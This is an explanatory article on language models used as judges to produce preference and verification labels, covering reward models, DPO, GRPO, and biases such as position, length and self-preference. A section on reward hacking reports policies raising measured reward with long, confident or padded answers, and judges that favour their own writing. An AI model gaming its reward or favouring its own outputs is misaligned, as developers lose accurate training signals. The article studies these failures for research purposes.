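# Chain-of-thought critiques as reward signals: how language model judges produce preference and verification labels

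## Why language models came to write the labels that train other models

A large language model can read a question and one or more answers, reason about them in writing, and end with a score, a choice between two answers, or a label of "correct" or "incorrect". This is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use it to compare chatbots. They also use the model's conclusions as labels to train other models, sometimes including the one that wrote the answers.

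The *judge* is the language model that evaluates answers, whether a developer has only prompted it to do so or has also trained it. Its *critique* is the reasoning it writes about an answer, which many papers call a "rationale". Its *verdict* is the score or choice at the end. The critique and verdict together make a *judgment*.

Labels matter in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Fine-tuning needs answers to imitate, while the other two need judgments about which answers are good. For years, people made most of those judgments.

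### Two kinds of label

A *preference label* records that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Suppose a parent asks a model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. Answer A explains in two plain sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Answer B is also accurate but opens with a formula. A labeler picks A, and the record contains the prompt, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. The record doesn't show whether A is good in absolute terms. Lambert points out that both answers can be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to chosen and rejected before training.

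A *verification label* records whether a single answer is correct. Suppose a problem asks for the price of twelve pens when a pack of three costs $2. One answer divides twelve by three to get four packs, then multiplies four by two and gets $9. The correct price is $8, so the label is "incorrect". Such labels usually come from comparing the final answer with a known solution, without checking the reasoning, so an answer that makes two mistakes but still reaches $8 is labeled "correct".

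Verification labels train a *verifier*, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct. In the classic version, the model outputs a probability $p$ that the answer is correct, and training minimizes $-[\,r\log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,]$, where $r$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A developer can also turn verification labels into preference labels by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same problem. Preference labels can't be turned into verification labels, because the preferred answer in a pair may still be wrong.

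### From human labels to a reward model and a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard three-stage method for training language models on human preferences, then proposes a simpler alternative. In the standard method, developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

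The reward model rests on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

To learn the scores, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces one number, and minimize a loss over the labeled pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

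$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt. The trained model is a *scalar reward model*, which outputs one number per answer and no written reasoning.

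The model in training now becomes the *policy*. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

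where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from.

### DPO, GRPO and Best-of-N

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a normalizing factor. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the policy: $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on labeled pairs with no separate reward model:

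$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and trains the policy to increase the chosen answer's ratio relative to the rejected answer's. Pairs that the policy currently ranks against the label get the most weight in the update. This helps when the label is right, but it also gives more weight to a mislabeled pair that the policy had ranked correctly. Lambert notes two other weaknesses of DPO. The probabilities of both answers can fall during training, as long as the rejected answer's falls further. The pairs also usually come from earlier or different models, so the policy gets no feedback on its current outputs.

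*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) works on fresh answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a cheaper form of an older reinforcement learning method that had to train a second large model just to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with an average. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, a scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward relative to the group:

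$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with a cap on the size of each step and the usual penalty for drift. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Its 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewards can also be bare verification labels. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for any other.

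If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If all eight get the same label, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. If all eight are wrong but a judge passes one by mistake, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the mislabeled answer gets an advantage of 2.65, which is larger than either correct answer received in the first case. Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers drop the division for that reason.

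In *best-of-N*, the model writes N answers, a verifier or reward model scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring one. This is a common way to test a scorer, because a useless scorer does no better than a random pick. Best-of-N involves no training, but a similar method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring answers.

### Reward hacking

All these methods optimize a stand-in for what developers want. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without becoming better by the intended standard. Lambert gives examples from scalar reward models: long, confident answers that score well but are unhelpful, or rare words repeated because the reward model happened to favor them. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same task. A reward-hacking policy may score well on new prompts too,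 even though its reward no longer tracks the intended standard.

In an experiment published in 2022 and recounted by Lambert, Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in two and trained one reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first model and scored its answers with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. If anything, the test is lenient, because two models trained on halves of the same data probably share many errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error would score well on both.

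The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats reward hacking as pervasive and explains part of the mechanism. As the policy changes, it produces answers increasingly unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

Language model judges can also be misled. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewarded answers to factual questions by comparing each response with the known answer and giving 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The paper cautions that a weaker judge may mark an overlong wrong response as correct and so mislead the policy. A judge without the known answer has less information for catching such errors.

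### Why human labels became a bottleneck

Price is the obvious reason. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Human labels also take longer to get. He says a smallish contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and that buyers have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead and should expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

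Human labels also become outdated. Preference tuning works best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, and the model being trained changes with every round, so each round needs new labels.

Spending more on human labels helps less when the answers are hard for people to check. Preference labels work because choosing the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one. Much of that advantage disappears with two long proofs, or two programs of several hundred lines, because the labeler may have to redo the work to find the one bad step. A labeler who lacks the time or skill to do that has to judge by what is easy to see. Several of the biases that Lambert lists for human preference data are of this kind, such as a preference for length, certain formatting, or agreement with the user's stated opinion.

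Pan and colleagues identify two faults in labels from models: judges tend to favor their own writing, and they tend to favor an answer for its position in the prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. The added bias is a bigger problem for training than it sounds, because noise largely averages out over many labels, whereas a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Lambert also reports that leading developers still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for establishing ground truth and for problems at the edge of what models can do.

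### What a judge that reasons in writing offered

A language model judge can produce a label without writing anything. In Constitutional AI, the 2022 Anthropic method that gave reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) its name, a model chose between answers using written principles. With early models, developers could find the choice by checking whether the letter "A" or "B" had the higher probability. Lambert says that the more common approach today is to have the model explain its reasoning and then choose.

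A language model judge needs few or no new human labels. Plain-language instructions replace the training set, so a developer who wants to reward brevity instead of detail can rewrite the prompt. Developers can use existing labels to test the judge.

A language model judge that writes critiques can also spend more computation on hard cases. A scalar reward model reads an answer once and outputs a score, however subtle the flaw, while a judge writing a critique can work through the solution line by line. A developer can also sample several critiques of the same answer and combine their verdicts. Some of the studies Lambert cites found that this gave a better estimate.

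People can also read a written critique. If a language model writes that the third line of a proof is wrong, a developer can check that line, whereas a score of 0.3 doesn't show where the problem is.

Sources disagree on whether written reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate. A model trained to write a critique and then a verdict that serves as the reward is a *generative reward model*. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes such models as more accurate and more interpretable than scalar ones. Lambert writes that they tend to score lower than existing reward models on tests of reward models. Readable reasons, though appealing, therefore cannot replace a measured comparison on answers whose labels are known.

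Work on language model judges follows a fairly regular order. A developer prompts a model for judgments and converts its verdicts into preference or verification labels. Because judges make mistakes, the developer then selects the critiques that are good enough to learn from and uses them to train a verifier or a specialized judge. Some developers let a model label its own answers, which is called self-rewarding. Developers also need to check whether the judge's reasons are sound. The purpose of most of this work is to train another model on the judge's scores.

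At every step, developers can often check a verdict against a known label but usually cannot check a critique that way. In the pens example, one judge writes that twelve divided by three is four, that four times two is eight, and that the answer of $9 is therefore incorrect. Another writes that twelve divided by three is three, so the answer must be incorrect. Both verdicts match the label, so a developer who rewards judges only for matching verdicts (*outcome-only training*) rewards both equally, even though the second judge's arithmetic is wrong. A judge that guesses between the two possible verdicts will also be right about half the time on a balanced set of answers. Catching the bad critique requires a person to read it, a second model that may have the same weakness, or a trusted record of where the error lies, and each of these brings back some of the expense that the judge was supposed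 to remove.

The founding experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than those of 2026. *DeepSeekMath* reported in early 2024 that GPT-4 solved 52.9% of the MATH problems. According to Lambert, judges became dependable with GPT-4 and its peers, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were not yet reliable enough to supervise a data pipeline. Scores from those years can still be used to compare methods on the same model, but they are a poor guide to how well a judge performs now.

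## Turning a written judgment into a label

A judge outputs text, but the training methods described above need a number or a choice. A developer therefore has to decide what kind of verdict to ask for and how to convert it into a label. Those two decisions can change which label the same critique yields.

### What goes into the prompt

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the prompts they used to make GPT-4 and two weaker models judge chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their question set, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, and researchers now also use it to test judges. The prompt for comparing two answers contains the user's question, both answers between markers, and a paragraph of instructions. The judge should weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and should ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants'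 names. It writes a short comparison, then gives its verdict as A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets so that a program can find it.

The critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model generates text in order and an explanation written after the verdict can only justify that verdict.

Developers can also add a rubric that explains what each score means, worked examples, or a reference solution. When Zheng and colleagues put three example judgments in the prompt, the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were switched rose from 65% to 77.5%. Each call cost four times as much, and they warned that more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

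### Scores, choices and yes/no verdicts

Scoring each answer separately, such as 7 out of 10, is practical when there are many answers to rank. Scoring 64 answers takes 64 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. But answers of similar quality often get the same score. GPT-4's single scores matched human votes on 60% of first-turn MT-Bench comparisons when ties were counted, against 66% for its direct comparisons. Both reached 85% when ties were left out. Scores may also shift when a developer replaces the judge model, because a 7 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of quality.

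A choice between two answers gives a preference label directly and can pick up small differences, since the judge sees both answers at once. It takes more compute, and the order of the answers can change the result. Giving the judge more options doesn't seem to help. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The model was right 74.2% of the time when it had to pick a side, 73.2% when it could also declare a tie, and 70.0% on a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse".

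Ties also make published agreement figures hard to compare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and reported Cohen's kappa alongside plain agreement. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. Their percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

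A yes/no verdict on correctness suits problems with a right answer, and it gives a verification label in one call. Judges usually err by accepting wrong answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had several models judge answers to factual questions, only 23.2% of which were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, accepted 57.8% of the answers when shown them alone and 88.0% when also shown the reasoning behind them. Seeing the reasoning didn't raise the acceptance rate of GPT-4o, the stronger judge, which accepted 44.0% without it and 41.2% with it. Both rates were still far above the share of correct answers.

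A judge can even accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the total price of some books, and it correctly answered $280. When it had to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it listed the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. In a very small test of 20 judgments on ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6. Having it write a solution without seeing the answers, and then showing it that solution as a reference, cut it to 3.

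### From words to a number

The simplest method is to parse the text with a program that finds the score or letter and discards any output in the wrong format. This works with every model, but it loses information about how close the decision was.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A developer can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict should appear and rescale them to add up to one. If A has 0.6 and B has 0.2, the rescaled probability of A is 0.75. Using 0.75 as the training target gives a *soft label*, and rounding it to 1 gives a *hard label*. The same method works for "Yes" and "No", and some trained verifiers use it.

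For scores, the probabilities give an expected score:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{K} i \, P(i)$$

where $K$ is the top score and $P(i)$ is the probability of score $i$. Suppose a judge scores two answers out of ten:

| | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.8 |

Parsing the most likely score gives a tie at 8, but the expected scores favor A. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most likely scores on a nine-point scale tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and that the expected score picked the better answer on 72% of those pairs. Across all their tests, the average beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

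The method gains little when the model puts nearly all its probability on one score. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) includes an output where the model assigned 99.7% probability to a score of 3 and almost all the rest to a score of 2, which gives an expected score of 2.997.

Critiques complicate this, because the probability at the end depends on the critique the judge happened to write. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for scoring image and video captions, treats the probability of a score as an average over possible critiques $R_j$:

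$$P(i) = \sum_j P(i \mid R_j)\, P(R_j)$$

A developer can sample several critiques and average the resulting probabilities. If three critiques lead to probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10 for answer A, the average is 0.68, which reflects a disagreement that the developer could not see from one critique.

To handle order effects, the developer asks the judge twice, switching the order of the answers. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The soft label for A is the average, 0.6. A developer who parsed the two verdicts instead would get A and then B, and would have to record a tie. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that wrote critiques and could declare ties. They found that combining the probabilities before picking a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

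A reward model can learn from a soft label $q$ with a small change to the Bradley-Terry loss. If $\Delta$ is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, so the optimal gap between the two rewards is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so overconfident labels can push a reward model to extremes.

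### Constitutional AI and the problem of extreme probabilities

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. They used the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) as soft labels.

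This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used the reward model for reinforcement learning. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the judge model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time.

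Asking the judge to think step by step before choosing clearly improved the accuracy of larger models on 438 test comparisons, and averaging over five critiques improved it slightly more. But the critiques usually ended by naming the better reply, so the probability the judge then assigned to each reply was close to 0 or 1. That probability mostly measures whether the verdict will match the critique, rather than whether the critique is right.

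Bai and colleagues dealt with this by *clamping* the probabilities, which means moving any value outside a chosen range to its nearest edge. A range of 20% to 80% helped a little, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping is crude, because the narrower range turns both 65% and 99% into 60%, so the reward model receives the same label for a narrow preference and a strong one. The policy trained on labels from written reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels produced without it.

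*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, also gave consistently overconfident probabilities when judging debates, while people judging the same debates were underconfident.

### RLAIF and agreement with people

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) directly compared human labels with model labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which Constitutional AI had not done. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general model with no special training as a judge. It first wrote a critique of two answers. The researchers then added the critique to the prompt and read the model's probabilities for "1" and "2". They repeated this with the answers switched and averaged the results.

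They checked the labels against human preferences on three to four thousand examples per task:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, critique first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, critique first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Written reasoning helped by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is close to what sampling error could produce on test sets of this size. The best result for harmlessness, 72.1%, came from two worked examples and no critique. The 78.0% for summaries is still good, because human labelers agreed with each other on only 73–77% of such comparisons.

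Agreement was lower with repeated sampling. A single critique, written by always taking the most likely next token, gave 78.0%. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled critiques gave between 72.8% and 76.2%, with lower agreement at higher temperatures (settings that make the output more random). Lee and colleagues suspected that random sampling produced worse critiques. One high-temperature critique praised the second summary for mentioning that some kittens had a parasite called Giardia, when only the first summary named it. The temperature changed along with the number of samples, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging itself is harmful. Using 4 samples instead of 16 made almost no difference.

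Training on model labels worked about as well as training on human labels. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on model labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. In a direct comparison, the two policies tied. Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label cost $0.06, including judging each pair in both orders, and a human label $0.67.

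Small differences in agreement may matter more than they appear to. In 59% of comparisons, raters preferred summaries from a policy trained on labels with 78.0% agreement to those from a policy trained on labels with 76.1% agreement. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate on human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. This is only one pair of policies, but it suggests that a reward model's test accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it.

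Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model. They had a judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10, rescaled the expected score to run from −1 to 1, and used it as the reward. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from a judge of the same size.

### Position bias

Lee and colleagues measured *position bias* by having the judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order switched the second time. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56%. In those cases, the large model nearly always favored the first answer and the smallest favored the second, so a developer has to measure the bias for each judge before correcting for it.

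Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same result each time.

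Position bias also depends on the task. In the same tests on MT-Bench, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the model on SummEval, a set of summaries, and found 908 pairs where switching the order exposed a bias, compared with 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Haiku favored the second position in 794 of its 908 pairs. According to Pan and colleagues, position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

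*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models, but this result is less convincing because the test used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that judges correctly called identical answers a tie, even though the same judges showed strong position bias on answers that were merely similar.

The standard remedy is to ask in both orders, which doubles the cost. At large scale, a developer can instead randomize the order, so that the bias turns into noise. *DIAL* (2026) describes two other approaches: training the judge to resist the bias, and estimating the bias as part of the Bradley-Terry model. In a simple version of the second, the probability of choosing A is

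$$P(A) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,o\big)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two answers' quality scores, $o$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, and $b$ is the judge's preference for the first position. For the judge that gave A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, $b$ is 0.90 and the corrected probability of A is 0.62, close to the simple average of 0.60. The advantage is that once a developer has estimated $b$ from many pairs, new pairs may not need two calls.

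Single scores have an order effect too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's score depends on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores. Averaging the judge's scores across several balanced orders of that list corrects for this.

### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested *length bias*, also called verbosity bias, by padding the lists in 23 answers with reworded copies of their own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The standard prompt already included an instruction not to let length influence the judgment, so an instruction alone doesn't reliably prevent the bias.

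Two recent studies tested for length bias in different ways and got different results. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik gave judges pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and measured how much more often they chose the longer one. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, so a near-zero correlation doesn't rule out a preference for padding. The padding test matters more to a developer who plans to train on a judge's labels, because a policy can easily learn to pad.

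Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content (scores from +0.40 to +0.76). On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

One remedy is to convert all answers to the same format before judging. To correct for length, developers can estimate how a length difference changes the chance of winning, then calculate the win rate for answers of equal length. When Lee and colleagues applied this correction to their human ratings, the win rate for model-labeled training fell from 71% to 59%. Developers can also control for length when they choose which pairs to train on, as later work on meta-judges did.

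### Self-preference

A judge's *self-preference* is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes this objection to studies that rely on win rates alone. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they didn't think this was enough evidence to establish a bias.

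Later studies compare a judge's opinion of its own answer with other judges' opinions of the same answer. *UDA* (2025) did this on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, and found differences from −38% to +90%, so some models underrate themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

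Hiding the models' names doesn't fix the bias. In the medical test, revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. Rubrics don't reliably fix it either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges checked answers against specific criteria. The effect was stronger when a judge correctly identified the answer as its own.

It is better to use a judge from a different developer, or a panel of several judges. This may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Where answers can be checked, a developer can compare how often a judge passes its own wrong answers with how often it passes other models' wrong answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead used three other models as a reference standard, which is only as reliable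 as those models.

### When writing a critique first improves the verdict

Writing a short critique first often makes a judge worse at scoring single answers. When Wang and colleagues used expected scores, leaving out the critique gave better results in 30 of 40 cases, which included both single-answer and pairwise scoring. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer at a time, was 79.3% accurate on RewardBench without a critique and 72.7% with one. They attribute this to the critique committing the judge to one line of argument, which concentrates the probabilities around one score and removes the finer information.

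Results differed when the judges chose between two answers. A critique raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%, apparently because smaller judges need the extra steps to compare two texts. For GPT-4o, a critique lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 90.5% to 88.6% but raised it on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3%.

Those experiments used models without special training in long reasoning and prompted them for a brief explanation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models that can reason at length before answering. With reasoning turned on, they were about 10 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench and used less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to the prompt without reasoning used more than eight times the computation and helped only modestly.

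The type of question explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped most in math and coding, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. It made little difference for short factual questions and sometimes hurt by introducing irrelevant considerations. A critique is therefore a sensible default for verification labels. For preference labels, a developer should test the judge with and without a critique on pairs with known labels.

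Combining remedies can also help. Soumik had judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, using a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o showed no statistically significant gain.

All these tests score only the verdict. In an example from Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 rejected a summary partly because of a claim the summary never made, that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college. The label records only which summary PaLM 2 preferred.

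## Choosing which synthetic critiques to train on

A developer needs critiques to train a judge. People seldom write them, because explaining what is wrong with an answer takes longer than labeling it. Usually a language model writes them instead, which makes them *synthetic* critiques. Some will contain errors like PaLM 2's complaint about the girlfriend's graduation, so the developer has to choose which ones to keep.

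The usual filter needs only answers with known labels. The developer asks a model to critique each answer and give a verdict, then keeps the critique if the verdict matches the label. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) call this the naive approach in *Generative Verifiers* and say that the critiques it keeps are often still poor, because some matching verdicts are lucky guesses.

### How much the filter lets through

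Suppose that a share $s$ of the critiques is sound and always ends in the right verdict, while the rest are unsound and end in a guess. The filter keeps all the sound critiques and half of the unsound ones, so the unsound share of what survives is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)}{s+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

Suppose sound critiques always reach the correct verdict and unsound ones do so half the time. If 40 of 100 critiques are sound, discarding those with wrong verdicts leaves 70, of which 30 (43%) are unsound. If 80 are sound, it leaves 90, of which 10 (11%) are unsound. A developer can also calculate these figures from the judge's measured accuracy. On average, as many unsound critiques reach the correct verdict as the wrong one, so if a judge is 70% accurate, 30 unsound critiques remain for every 40 sound ones.

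The calculation assumes two possible verdicts, correct labels, and unsound critiques that are right exactly half the time. The actual rate could be lower or higher. Bad reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict is easy to catch, so if unsound critiques are right only 20% of the time, their share of the survivors at $s = 0.4$ falls from 43% to 23%. But a judge may detect that an answer is wrong and then produce a false reason. If unsound critiques are right 80% of the time, their share rises to 55%.

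When the judge is lenient, the filter is weaker for answers labeled correct. A judge that approves everything gives the right verdict on every correct answer, so the filter keeps all its critiques of those answers, even the careless ones.

Sampling several critiques per answer can also make the leak worse. If a judge guesses five times about an answer it doesn't understand, there is a 97% chance that at least one verdict matches the label. A developer who keeps any matching critique will train on unsound critiques of nearly all such answers. Requiring at least three of the five verdicts to match lowers the chance to 50%, and requiring all five lowers it to 3%. However, requiring all five also removes answers that the judge finds hard but sometimes understands, and those may be the most useful to learn from.

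Wrong labels can also make the filter discard sound critiques. For example, a sound critique of the pens answer that reached $8 through two mistakes might point out both and conclude "incorrect". The filter would then discard it, but keep a critique that overlooks both mistakes.

### Showing the judge a correct solution

Zhang and colleagues used *reference-guided grading* to improve the critiques before filtering them. They showed the judge a known correct solution while it wrote. They worked with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

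1. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers took up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem.
2. The same model then graded each solution. Its prompt contained the problem, the solution to grade, and another solution that reached the right answer. It had to act as a math teacher, use the second solution to find any wrong step, and end with "Yes" or "No".
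3. The researchers filtered the critiques by verdict. They used only solutions where more than half of the critiques agreed with the answer-checking program.
4. They removed the reference solution from the prompt before training, because the verifier would not have one in use.

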